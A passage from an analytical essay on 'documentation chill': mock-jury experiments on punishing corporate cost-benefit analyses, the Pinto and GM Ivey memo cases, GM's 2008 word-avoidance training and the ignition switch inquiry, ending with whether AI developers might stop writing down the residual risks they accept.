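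Gioia's second vote is another example, despite his own explanation. He knew how the tank failed and expected deaths, but he voted against a recall. The comparison with other small cars gave him a reason to accept a danger he understood. He may be right that the decision did not feel like a moral one at the time, since a person can know every relevant fact and still not notice the moral question.

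The decision to launch the car in September 1970 is harder to classify. MacDonald could have believed that the tank was in the safest place for side collisions while knowing that it leaked in rear collisions. Alexander and Iacocca also approved the car, and they may have given the leaks more thought than he did, or less. A short note from any of them listing the dangers they had considered and why they went ahead would answer much of the question, but it would also have helped Grimshaw's lawyers.

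## Do jurors punish companies for calculating? The experiments

The Grimshaw trial can't show how much a written calculation hurts a company in court, because the jurors never saw the 1973 analysis and had six months of other evidence to consider. Researchers can isolate that effect in an experiment by describing the same accident to several groups of people, varying what the company wrote down, and comparing the punishments each group chooses.

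W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people trade money against risk, took up the question after a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages in 1999. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he presented a car accident case to almost 500 adults eligible for jury service to test whether they would punish a company for analysing a risk even if it had done the analysis properly.

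### One car, several sets of papers

The company in the story had sold a car with a dangerous electrical system, and people had burned to death. Changing the design would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths, at a cost of $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design of its future cars. Each participant read one version of the story and standard jury instructions on punitive damages, then said whether the company should pay punitive damages and, if so, how much.

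In the basic version the company did no analysis. It thought the design might carry some risk but did not believe the risk was significant, and it pointed out that the car had one of the best safety records in its class. In other versions the company compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives. In one it valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the compensation, and in another at $3 million, then NHTSA's figure for the value of a statistical life. Ten lives come to $8 million or $30 million at those values, so in both versions the company concluded that a $40 million change was not worth making.

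Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, later summarised the results, together with those of a smaller follow-up with 206 people.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| No analysis, and a cheaper change ($1 million per life saved) | 92% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same as with no analysis | $3.5 million |
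| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: a staff engineer's analysis that the company said it never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: analysis, with an explanation of what such studies are for | 76% | $1 million |

In an early abstract of the study, Viscusi wrote that analyses made punitive damages more frequent, but in his later summary he described a difference in the size of the awards. The share of people favouring punitive damages had little room to rise, since 85 percent wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis.

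The medians exaggerate the effect. The experiment became a chapter of *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book that Viscusi wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and three others. Feigenson's review of the book, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), also reports the geometric means, which are averages that a few enormous awards can't dominate. By this measure, awards against companies that had done an analysis were one and a half times as high as awards against the company that had done none, while the median was ten times as high. People probably favour round figures such as $1 million and $10 million when naming a punishment, so a modest change in how many choose each figure could move the median from one to the other.

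Feigenson also noticed that the difference in award size was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen, and researchers normally want less than one in twenty. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a sound analysis did not protect the company, and weaker evidence that it increased the punishment.

### A number to beat

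The median award against the company that valued a life at $3 million was nearly three times as large as the median award against the company that used $800,000. Viscusi had reason to expect leniency towards the first company, because it valued its customers' lives almost four times as highly and followed the practice of the agency that sets car safety standards.

His explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. A juror who wants to teach the company to care more about safety has to choose a sum, and the instructions give little help. The juror can start from the company's own value for a life. If the company already counts a death at $3 million, the juror may feel that the penalty has to be well above $3 million to have any effect.

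Feigenson describes another experiment from the book that shows how strongly anchors affect punitive awards. Mock jurors heard about an environmental accident for which the company had already paid $24.5 million in compensation. The median punitive award was $15 million when the victims' lawyer asked for between $15 million and $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer asked for between $50 million and $150 million.

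But anchoring doesn't easily explain all of Viscusi's results. Every version of his story mentioned the $800,000 in compensation, so the company that valued a life at $800,000 gave jurors no new figure for a death. The median award against it was still $3.5 million instead of $1 million. Something about the analysis besides the size of its number seems to have affected people.

The evidence that the higher value of life increased awards is also weaker than the medians suggest. The geometric mean award was only 20 percent higher in the $3 million version than in the $800,000 version. A 50 percent gap between larger groups could arise by chance one time in fifteen, so a 20 percent gap between smaller groups could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that a company gained nothing by placing a higher value on life.

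### An analysis nobody used, and one the company defended

In a follow-up study, Viscusi (2002) tested whether a company could escape the extra punishment and reported that awards varied with how the company presented its analysis.

In one version, a staff engineer did the analysis, and the company said the analysis had played no part in the design. This version is the closest to Ford's situation, since nothing shows that Ford used the Grush-Saunby report to design the Pinto. The median award was $3 million, three times the median for the company with no analysis in its files. Participants may not have believed the company. If a real jury did not either, an unused study could cost a company almost as much as one it had followed.

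In the other version, the company explained that it had done similar analyses of other safety measures, which had led to stronger doors, stability controls and other improvements. It said that this time the extra cost to consumers was too great for the benefit, and that it had made other changes that might save more lives for less money. The share of people who wanted punitive damages fell to 76 percent, the lowest in either study, and the median award fell back to $1 million.

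With groups of about a hundred people, chance would produce a drop as large as the one from 85 to 76 percent about one time in ten. The 13-point gap between the company that explained its analysis and the one that disowned it is less likely to be due to chance. So a few sentences about the purpose of the analysis removed most or all of the extra punishment.

But those sentences gave the company a record of acting on its studies, described the cost as falling on consumers, and presented the decision as a choice between ways of saving lives. The follow-up can't show which of these changes mattered.

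### What the jurors may have been punishing

Viscusi concluded that jurors punish companies for balancing risk against cost, but his versions also differed in what the company believed about the risk. In the wording he quotes, the company without an analysis did not believe the risk was significant. The company with an analysis multiplied ten expected deaths by a dollar value, so it did expect people to die. Some participants may have been punishing that knowledge rather than the arithmetic, and jurors are told to consider such knowledge under the law of punitive damages. A cleaner comparison would include a company that expected the same ten deaths, wrote the number down, and sold the car without assigning the deaths a dollar value.

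The analysis may also have been unsound. Viscusi later wrote that around the time of the 1999 General Motors trial, economists put the value of a statistical life at roughly $7 million. At that value, ten lives are worth $70 million, so a company that refused to spend $40 million to save them chose wrongly. The participants who thought it should have changed the design were therefore right by Viscusi's own preferred method, though few of them can have known it. A company that copies the safety regulator's figure still has a good defense against a charge of recklessness, which requires much more than a mistaken value.

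The company that valued a life at $3 million did no better than the one that used $800,000, which suggests that the participants weren't objecting mainly to low values. Both figures may have seemed insultingly low to people who had just read about a death by burning, but in that case a company could hardly choose a figure that would satisfy them. Viscusi was unsure whether the $9.1 million that the Department of Transportation was using by 2015 would persuade jurors that the company took safety seriously or give them a higher anchor for damages.

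The experiment provides little evidence about concealment, because nobody in the story hid a report or lied to a regulator, and the company corrected its later cars. Real plaintiffs usually also allege some concealment, so jurors in real trials may be angry about that and hardly care about the calculation.

Suspicion that the company was putting profit first is a more promising explanation for the anger. Feigenson points out that a proper analysis includes costs to society, such as higher prices and the loss of other safety improvements that the same money could have bought. Some versions of the story did not make this clear, so a reader could easily suppose that the company was comparing its customers' lives with its own earnings. The company fared best in the version that mentioned costs to consumers and other ways of saving lives, as one would expect if suspicion about profit explained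 part of the anger.

Feigenson also suspects that the Pinto itself affected the results. A participant who read about a car company, burn deaths and a cost-benefit analysis may have thought of Ford and filled in the missing details. Even a specialist, the psychologist Robert MacCoun, did this in his published comment on the experiment, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. He found the result unsurprising on the grounds that Ford had rejected an $11 change to each Pinto after expecting it to prevent almost 200 burn deaths. That is the conventional account, which confuses the rollover analysis with a decision about the Pinto. If participants made the same connection, some of the punishment that Viscusi measured came from a false story about an earlier calculation.

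### Hindsight, or a disagreement about values

Viscusi thought that hindsight misled the jurors. Before an accident, the company compares the cost of changing every car with a small chance of harm in each, but afterwards jurors may compare the cost of changing one car with the death of a particular person. Viscusi gave the example of a six-year-old boy thrown from a Chrysler minivan when the rear door opened in a crash. A new latch part would have cost 50 cents a vehicle, and hardly anyone who compares 50 cents with a child's death can conclude that the company was right to save the money.

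MacCoun accepted Viscusi's figures for the sake of argument and agreed that such a comparison would be unfair to the company, but he disputed the diagnosis of *hindsight bias*. Psychologists reserve that term for the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. To detect it, a researcher has to compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. Every participant in Viscusi's experiment knew that people had died, so hindsight can't explain why some versions produced larger awards than others. Viscusi also didn't show that participants who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely.

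MacCoun suggested that some possible explanations involve a clash of values between risk analysts and ordinary people. If one of these is right, the participants understood what the company had done and thought it was wrong.

Research on *taboo trade-offs* helps explain why jurors might punish companies for calculating. These are exchanges between money and something people hold sacred, such as a life. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a child's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. People condemned him for spending the money on other needs. They also thought less of him if he chose the child after long reflection rather than at once, because they believed a decent person shouldn't need time to think about it. But they thought better of him for reflecting longer when he had to choose between two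 children.

On this account, the care put into an analysis is what offends people, because a company that produced a table looks as if it had thought about how much its customers were worth, whereas one that never considered the matter looks negligent. The account also fits the most successful version in Viscusi's follow-up, in which the company said it had chosen changes that might save more lives for less money. This presented the decision as a choice between some lives and others instead of between lives and money. The public sees that as a hard decision and respects people for taking it seriously.

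Feigenson adds that people ordinarily blame intentional harm most and unforeseeable accidents least. Deaths from a mass-produced car are both accidental and expected, so jurors who judge this way can reasonably assign the company a lot of blame or very little.

### Judges and better instructions

Viscusi also tested judges, who could decide these cases instead if jurors handle them badly. He asked both groups about an airline that had declined to make a $2,000 repair to a cargo door. In each version the expected loss was $1,500, so the repair cost slightly more than it was worth. The versions ranged from a one in ten chance of $15,000 in property damage to a one in a million chance of a crash that would kill 290 people and cost $1.5 billion.

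According to Feigenson, 84 percent of the mock jurors favoured punitive damages, compared with about 30 percent of some 90 judges. Between 74 and 78 percent of the jurors favoured them when only property was at stake, and about 95 percent did when people had died. But 69 percent of the judges also wanted to punish the airline when 290 people had died, although it had not even been negligent under Hand's formula.

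In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi concluded that judges made fewer errors than jurors and were less likely to demand zero risk. He was more guarded in *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, finding that judges also made systematic mistakes, particularly about very unlikely, very large disasters. Feigenson instead takes the cargo door example to show that when so many judges depart from the economist's answer, the economist may have left something out. People might reasonably think that an airline should repair a door unless the cost is far out of proportion to the danger, and $2,000 is not far out of proportion to $1,500.

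Viscusi also tested whether instructions could make jurors behave more like economists. Two legal economists, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, had drafted a set based on the chance that a company escapes paying for the harm it does. If it escapes half the time, it has to pay double when it is caught, so the punitive damages should equal the compensation. If it escapes nine times in ten, they should be nine times the compensation. In general,

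punitive damages = compensation × q / (1 − q),

where q is the chance of escaping. Applied to Richard Grimshaw's $2.84 million in compensation, the formula justifies the final $3.5 million award if Ford was escaping liability for about 55 percent of such harm. The jury's $125 million would require about 98 percent.

The instructions included a table of the multipliers, so jurors only had to estimate q, look up the number and multiply. Seven percent gave no figure for this step and another 78 percent gave a wrong one. When the company had a 99 percent chance of escaping and the right multiplier was 99, the average juror's figure implied a multiplier of less than 2. Feigenson thinks Viscusi blamed the jurors too quickly. The instructions were about 600 words long and used a style of reasoning that few jurors had seen before, and simpler instructions might have worked better.

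Viscusi concluded in 2002 that neither risk analyses nor these instructions could make jurors' awards efficient. The result about explanation is more useful to companies, because a defendant can't choose the jury's instructions, but its lawyers can tell the jurors what an analysis was for.

### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

Viscusi's participants read a short summary alone and wrote down a number, whereas real jurors listen to both sides for days or months and then deliberate together. Richard Lempert, a professor of law and sociology, argued that studies without deliberation could not by themselves justify taking punitive damages away from juries.

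*Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (Lempert, 1999) criticises a related study by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie. Some participants in that study decided whether a railroad should be allowed to run trains on a stretch of mountain track that federal safety officials had declared hazardous. Others learned that an accident had already happened there and decided whether to award punitive damages. A third of the first group would have kept the trains off the track, while two-thirds of the second group wanted to punish the railroad for running them.

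Hastie and Viscusi took this as evidence of hindsight bias. Lempert answered that people who raise their estimate of a risk after an accident are often learning from it. For example, people could estimate the danger of launching a space shuttle in cold weather more accurately after the Challenger exploded. He also objected that punitive damages exist mainly to punish immoral conduct, so jurors have not failed at their task if the damages they set don't manage risk efficiently. And since many injured people never sue, punitive damages may be too rare to be efficient, even if some individual awards are too high.

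Lempert thought that discussion might correct some of the jurors' errors. *Punitive Damages* later tested deliberation with more than 500 mock juries of six and found that deliberating made awards larger. Of the juries that awarded anything, 83 percent chose more than their median member had wanted beforehand, and 27 percent chose at least as much as their most severe member. Those results weaken the hope that deliberation would protect a company, but they don't show whether it would widen or narrow the gap between a company with an analysis and one without. One juror who understood the reason for the analysis might persuade the other five.

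The missing evidence is a more serious problem. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, argued that the materials in these experiments were very brief and strongly favoured the injured side. They left out much of what a defendant does at a trial, including its arguments and the damages it proposes. Viscusi's follow-up supports this criticism, since a short explanation from the company lowered the median award to what it was when the company had done no analysis.

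Lempert and Vidmar also pointed out that Exxon had paid for much of the research and cited it in court. The company was appealing a punitive award of about $5 billion for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Most of the studies appeared in law reviews, which seldom send social science to expert reviewers. Lempert, who had worked with Hastie and vouched for his integrity, thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the results because of Exxon's funding. But he worried that a company that chooses which questions to fund can produce a one-sided body of research even if every study is honest.

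According to Feigenson, juries in 74 American counties between 1988 and 1990 awarded punitive damages in 8.6 percent of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won, while the mock jurors awarded them 85 percent of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Viscusi wrote his story to raise the question of punishment and many real cases never raise it. Still, the 85 percent figure isn't a sound forecast of how often real juries would award punitive damages.

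Punitive awards in actual Florida cases were also smaller relative to compensation. Vidmar and a colleague found 20 product liability cases with punitive awards there between 1988 and 2000, and the typical award was 0.8 times the compensation. In Viscusi's experiment, $10 million is more than 12 times the compensation. Judges and settlements also reduce large awards, as happened in Grimshaw. Vidmar quotes Viscusi's own earlier finding that plaintiffs in product cases received only 29 percent of the punitive damages juries awarded them.

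Researchers disagree about whether real juries are harsher than judges. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, found that juries had made 95 percent of the 63 awards of $100 million or more that they identified. In survey data on court cases from 1996, juries also awarded punitive damages more often than judges, and in larger amounts. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, in *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, added the same survey's data for 1992 and 2001 and found that judges and juries awarded punitive damages in about the same ratio to compensation. Both findings could be true, because similar ratios don't rule out juries awarding punitive damages more often or making a few very large awards. Juries may also hear different kinds of cases than judges do.

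Mock trials can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in actual trials, as MacCoun wrote of the hindsight studies. Viscusi's work makes it plausible that a jury would hold even a competent risk analysis against a company, but it can't show how much a particular document would add to a verdict. A company would need to know that amount, and the odds of being sued, to work out whether writing the document was worth the risk.

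Also, the participants were jurors and judges, not engineers or managers, so the experiments don't show what companies do. A carmaker's lawyers might read about a single $4.8 billion verdict and tell its engineers to stop putting dollar values on lives, even though most juries never award punitive damages. Or the engineers might continue as before, because they can't choose between two designs without comparing what each costs and how many people it would save.

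## How companies changed what they wrote down

Lawsuits and investigations have forced carmakers to hand over many internal documents, which give some evidence of how managers, engineers and lawyers dealt with putting risks in writing. These documents are relevant to *documentation chill*, where an organisation writes down less about risk because it fears that someone will use the record against it.

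Four kinds of behaviour fit that description. A company may avoid studying a danger at all. Engineers may study it but not write down their conclusions. They may write the conclusions down in softer words. Or they may do the work under lawyers' direction, so that the company can claim it is confidential. Avoiding the study does more damage than softening the report, because colleagues can still learn something from a softly worded report.

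### The words Ford's lawyers forbade

Ford's lawyers had banned the word "problem" in public because, as Gioia explained, it suggested that the company was admitting fault. The approved word was "condition", even in service bulletins, the notices that tell dealers how to deal with known faults. The lawyers had also banned "failure".

Gioia left Ford in 1975, more than two years before the Grimshaw verdict, so the Pinto verdicts can't have caused the ban. Ford's lawyers already feared that plain words would hurt the company. Anyone who argues that the Pinto cases later changed how carmakers wrote has to account for this earlier habit.

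The ban also seems to have been narrow. Gioia's first job title at Ford was "Problem Analyst", so the word "problem" was evidently acceptable inside the company. In 1973, Grush and Saunby put 180 burn deaths in a table meant for a government agency. The lawyers were softening Ford's public language, but Gioia does not describe them telling engineers to stop studying dangers, leave conclusions unwritten or send their work through the legal office.

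### General Motors' two dollars a car

General Motors (GM) had a counterpart to Ford's 1973 analysis. In June of that year, Edward Ivey, a young engineer at GM's Oldsmobile division, wrote a page and a half about the cost of fatal fires. According to Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo*, he assumed that at most 500 people a year burned to death in GM cars, that each death cost $200,000, and that 41 million GM vehicles were on the road.

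500 × $200,000 ÷ 41,000,000 = $2.44

Ivey's figure was about $2.40 a car. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer's Memo Returns to Haunt GM*, he also calculated that avoiding future deaths would be worth $2.20 per new car. He made no recommendation and ended by writing that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life".

The arithmetic doesn't support the newspaper's reading that deaths cost GM too little to justify a safer design. Ivey divided the cost of one year's deaths by the number of cars on the road, so $2.40 is the cost per car per year. Over ten years that is about $24, or somewhat less if later costs are discounted. The $2.20 looks like an annual figure too, since a safer car would keep preventing deaths after its first year. An engineer who compared either number with the one-time price of a part would have undervalued the part roughly tenfold.

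It is also unclear whose losses Ivey was counting. The Los Angeles Times describes them as GM's, but he took the $200,000 from a government study, and the government's figure then measured losses to society. He admitted that nobody knew how many of the people found burned had died from the fire rather than the crash. The same uncertainty later made the count of Pinto deaths less reliable.

### Fifteen years of keeping the memo from juries

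In 1981 GM began a large effort to collect and analyse records that it might have to disclose in lawsuits over fuel fires. The Los Angeles Times attributes the company's alarm about an old memo to the damage similar documents had done to Ford. If so, the Pinto case directly affected how another carmaker treated its papers. But this is the newspaper's interpretation, and it concerns how GM handled an existing document, not what its engineers were writing in 1981.

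GM's lawyers interviewed Ivey twice. In 1981 he remembered writing the memo "for Oldsmobile management" to see how much the division could spend on fuel systems. One lawyer, Don Howard, noted that Ivey's documents were potentially among the most harmful GM could ever have to produce. Another, William Kemp, wrote after the 1983 interview that Ivey "did not do it on his own".

In September 1984 Ivey testified under oath that he did not know why he had written the memo and believed nobody had asked him to. He later testified at least 20 times without remembering more. GM's lawyers used this testimony to persuade judges to exclude the memo as one man's intellectual exercise. Richard Shapiro, a lawyer for GM, later said there was no inconsistency, because Ivey had only speculated in the interviews and people are more careful under oath. A Georgia judge, Gino Brogdon, called the memory loss "bizarre,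 disturbing" and probably a violation of Ivey's oath, but he found no evidence that GM or its lawyers had caused it.

The lawyers' notes came out in a Florida case over the death of Shane McGee, 13, who was burned in a fire in his family's 1983 Oldsmobile. GM twice told the McGees' lawyers that it had no documents about the memo. The judge threatened severe sanctions, read the notes, and ruled that the jury could see them along with the memo. In 1998 the jury ordered GM to pay $33 million. *General Motors Corp. v. McGee* (Gross, 2002), the appeal opinion that upheld the verdict, records that all of this was compensation. The jurors had declined to award punitive damages, although the judge had let them see both the calculation and evidence that GM had hidden it.

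In 1999, by contrast, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people who were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu after a drunk driver hit it. The award included the $4.8 billion in punitive damages that prompted Viscusi's experiments. The plaintiffs' lawyers used the memo and the interview notes to portray GM as callous and deceitful. The court later reduced the award, and GM appealed.

One jury imposed no punishment and another imposed a record one, though both cases featured the same memo and notes. The cars, crashes and other evidence differed, so nobody can say how much the memo added to the Malibu award. Even if the papers explained the whole award, the jurors may have been angrier that the papers were hidden than about the arithmetic in them.

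Ivey studied the danger and wrote down his conclusion in plain figures, so his conduct is not an example of documentation chill. GM's lawyers then withheld the record, which is different from not making one, although a manager who heard the story might well decide to make fewer records.

Whether hiding the memo paid is disputed. The Los Angeles Times suggested that GM might have done itself less harm by producing it at the start. James Butler, a Georgia lawyer who often sued the company, thought that the secrecy had saved GM hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and judgments. But keeping the memo out of court did not reliably protect GM. In 1993, a jury that had not seen it awarded $105 million to the parents of a 17-year-old who had died in a burning GM pickup. (An appeal court overturned that verdict, and the case settled.)

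### "Write smart"

By 2008 GM was teaching engineers to write with outside readers in mind. Slides from a training session for interior trim engineers on 31 January 2008 are attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement in which GM paid $35 million, the legal maximum, for reporting an ignition switch defect too late.

GM advised the engineers to "write smart" and to imagine their words in a major newspaper. As examples of what not to write, it gave them excerpts from documents that had embarrassed its rivals. One was a 1999 memo in which a DaimlerChrysler safety manager listed the pros and cons of a survey that NHTSA wanted about vehicles slipping from park into reverse. He called it a "significant risk" that the survey might lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored".

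That memo is the clearest evidence in these papers of why someone might avoid studying a danger. The manager treated knowing about it as a legal risk. The slide does not record whether DaimlerChrysler did the survey. GM presented the memo under the heading "State only the Facts", as if the mistake were in the wording.

The slides also listed nearly 70 words and phrases to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "Kevorkianesque", "rolling sarcophagus" and "Corvair-like". (The Pinto is not on the list.) Others were ordinary words in safety work, including "dangerous", "serious" and "life-threatening". GM suggested replacements for some of the words.

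| Word to avoid | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |
| Bad | Below specification |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |

"Condition" is the word that Ford's lawyers had approved more than thirty years earlier, and GM's list also included "problem" and "failure".

Some of this is good advice. An investigator learns more from "broke and separated 10 mm" than from "failed". GM had also reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company vehicles, and judged that 34 percent contained inappropriate language. It contrasted a remark about a driver's panicking wife and children with a precise description of windscreen wipers that ran for a few seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. The second comment is more useful to an engineer.

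But GM also listed "Dangerous … almost caused accident" as an unhelpful comment, even though the danger was the most important thing the driver could report about the fault. Managers need to know whether a fault could kill someone, as well as any measurements of how the part broke.

Carmakers also have to consider how regulators will read their documents. Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. If an engineer has already written "safety defect" in a report, the agency can use the report to argue that the five days began then. GM would have had this reason to avoid the phrase even if no jury had ever punished a company for a calculation, so the list can't be treated as only a reaction to the Pinto and Malibu verdicts.

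When it announced the settlement, NHTSA (2014) criticised GM for discouraging words that engineers need. A GM spokesman, quoted in Fox Business's *GM to engineers*, replied that the company's culture had changed since 2008 and that it now encouraged employees to discuss safety. The settlement requires GM's training to disavow statements like those in the slides. Most of GM's obligations under the settlement ended after three years, but this one has no end date.

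### A stall or an inconvenience

The ignition switches in the 2014 settlement could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine and power steering then cut out, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), GM admitted that the switches had caused at least 13 deaths and more than 50 crashes. For eleven years, nobody at the company treated them as a safety problem.

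GM hired Anton Valukas, a former United States attorney, to lead an inquiry. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) provides evidence about both wording and missing notes.

In February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice saying that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident because the switch needed so little force. The notice used the word "stall" and advised dealers to tell customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. GM did not send the notice to owners. The next month, engineers presented two "Best Solutions" to a committee, and neither involved improving the switch.

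GM left the plain word "stall" out of a later bulletin to dealers because staff regarded it as a "hot" word, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). This clearly softened the wording, and it would have made it harder for a dealer whose customer's car had stalled to recognise the fault in the bulletin.

Wording also affected how GM staff handled the defect. They classed the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, a phrase that ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* takes from Valukas's findings. Once a fault had that label, staff treated its repair as less urgent.

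The label may have been an honest mistake, however. Engineers had not connected the loose switch with airbags that failed to inflate, and they wrongly thought that drivers could still steer after a stall. They could therefore have called a stall an inconvenience without any concern about lawsuits. If so, a ban on euphemisms would not have corrected the misunderstanding behind the soft wording.

The Center for Auto Safety rejected this explanation. Its open letter, *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014), accused Valukas of leaving out material showing that GM's most senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the accusation is right, someone chose the mild label knowing that it understated the problem. Neither party is neutral, since the Center campaigns against carmakers and Valukas was working for GM's board.

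The dates also limit what the training slides can explain. GM gave that session to engineers who worked on trim, almost three years after it sent the 2005 notice. But the advice is probably older. One slide shows a headline about the number of recalls in 2003 and refers to the flood of recall news "this year", so it probably dates from 2003 or 2004 and GM kept using it.

### Meetings without notes

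Valukas also heard from several GM employees that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), which is hostile to the company, quotes the passage from his report. Valukas found no order against taking notes, and he compared the supposed rule to an urban myth that employees passed on and obeyed.

This is the best evidence of people discussing a danger and deliberately leaving no record. It also suggests that a reluctance to keep records can persist after its original cause is gone, because nobody at GM could identify an instruction that a manager might have withdrawn. The employees may have been reacting to the Malibu verdict, to an old remark by a lawyer, or to colleagues who also never took notes.

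The missing notes also made it harder to check later who had promised what. Staff at GM spoke of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing about it.

Meetings without notes also make the company's conduct harder to judge. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said the Valukas report had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost, according to DBusiness in *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. After so many interviews and documents, finding no such evidence is some reason to think it didn't happen. It is a weaker reason for the meetings where people took no notes, since a remark about cost there would have survived only in memory.

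Federal judge Jesse Furman later ruled that GM could withhold the notes of Valukas's employee interviews from people suing the company. Valukas's team had told employees that the interviews were confidential and would help GM seek legal advice. According to Courthouse News Service, Furman reasoned that the plaintiffs were no worse off than if the interviews had never happened, because they could question the same employees themselves. GM had already released Valukas's report and the documents cited in it, and its settlement with NHTSA required it to give the agency a complete copy of the report.

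Valukas was investigating after people had died, and Howard and Kemp were preparing for lawsuits when they interviewed Ivey. Both cases show lawyers keeping their own notes confidential, but they aren't evidence that engineers had begun to do their ordinary safety work, such as analyzing a new car's risks before it is built, under lawyers' direction.

### What engineers went on writing

GM's 2008 presentation, which banned the word "problem", is also good evidence that the company had not stopped writing about defects altogether. Before the advice on wording, the slides covered recent recalls and their causes. The recurring causes they listed included late design changes "driven by market need", incomplete follow-up of known issues, and "not recognizing buds of problems".

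It also gave details that would have been useful to a lawyer suing GM. In about 122,000 Chevrolet Cobalt coupes, the headliner, the padded lining of the roof, did not absorb enough energy, and GM estimated that fixing this would cost $8.9 million, or about $73 a car. GM traced the fault partly to inadequate mentoring of employees after four changes of manager in four years. In another case, four drivers had complained that a floor mat could hold down the accelerator of certain vans.

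Nine years after the Malibu verdict, GM was still writing down faults, their causes and what they would cost to fix, and was using the results to train engineers. Its rivals' engineers had not stopped writing things down either. The DaimlerChrysler manager wrote his memo more than twenty years after the Grimshaw verdict. In March 2000 a Ford engineer, Bharat Malhotra, recommended in writing that Ford repair door handles on vehicles from four model years. GM reproduced his sentence as another example of what can come out in court.

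Most of these records carry less legal risk than the ones that mock jurors punished. A slide about a recall describes a fault that the company has already agreed to correct. None of GM's case studies includes an estimate of how many people a fault would kill or a dollar value for a death. Engineers may seldom have made such calculations for their own designs even before the Pinto case, so the lack of these figures doesn't show that companies stopped producing them. Ford's April 1971 report on delaying fuel-tank protection contains none in the passages quoted in the Grimshaw appeal. Grush and Saunby were writing for a regulator, and nobody has settled who asked Ivey for his memo.

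The surviving papers are also a poor sample, because a lawsuit can turn up a candid memo but not an analysis that an engineer decided not to write. Counting memos therefore tends to make companies look more candid than they were, and collecting only the papers that lawyers used at trial tends to make them look more callous.

### A comparison that could show cause

To find out whether punishment changed what companies wrote, a researcher would need files on similar decisions from before and after a major verdict. The files might cover fuel-tank designs that several carmakers approved between 1970 and 1985. For each design, the researcher could record whether anyone estimated deaths, whether anyone compared them with the cost of a repair, how plainly the file described the danger, and whether a lawyer had commissioned the work.

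If written estimates of deaths became rarer after February 1978, the verdict might not be the cause. The federal rear-impact standard had taken effect with the 1977 models, and engineers with a fixed test to pass may have had less reason to estimate deaths themselves. The researcher would also need files from makers that had to meet the same standard but faced few American lawsuits. If written estimates became rarer at the companies most exposed to jury trials and stayed level at the others, the verdict would be a plausible cause.

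The sample would have to come from complete company archives, because papers released in lawsuits come disproportionately from products that hurt people. Interviews could help find analyses that engineers had discussed but not written down. Even then, the Grimshaw verdict might appear to have had little effect because lawyers at companies such as Ford had already been controlling the wording of documents for years before it.

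If GM recalled cars faster after it was forced to change its training in 2014, that would not establish that softer words delay repairs, because franker writing would be only one of several possible reasons. Fifteen people had left GM over the switches by the time Barra presented the report, and the settlement also required GM to speed up its recall decisions and meet NHTSA every month for a year.

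## Whether AI developers would stop writing down accepted risks

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, also have to accept risks. Before a release, a developer tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and it adds safeguards. It then decides whether to accept the residual risk, which is what remains after the safeguards. The most useful record of that decision would be a note written at the time that gives the size of the risk and the reason for accepting it. No such note has come to light from the managers who approved the Pinto, and AI developers could conclude from what happened to Ford that it is safer not to write one.

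The argument that developers would stop writing down accepted risks begins with a developer that knows of a residual risk and would decide better with a written estimate of it. If the model later hurts someone, that person's lawyers can obtain the estimate through discovery and show it to a jury, which may punish the company for having calculated the risk. Expecting this, the company doesn't write the estimate, so it makes a worse decision and more people get hurt.

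### When it pays not to write

A simple model helps to see how much this depends on the numbers, which are invented here purely for illustration. A company writes the analysis only if

V > p × D,

where V is what the written analysis is worth to the company, p is the chance of a lawsuit in which it comes out, and D is the extra penalty it brings.

Suppose the analysis is worth $1 million to the company, the chance of the lawsuit is 2 percent, and the extra penalty is $100 million. The expected penalty is $2 million, so the company comes out $1 million ahead by not writing the analysis. Suppose also that the analysis would have saved other people $10 million by preventing harm the company would never have had to pay for, so the company doesn't count it. Society then loses $11 million, which is that $10 million plus the $1 million the analysis was worth to the company. Avoiding the penalty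 doesn't offset this loss, because the penalty would only have moved money from the company to the people suing it.

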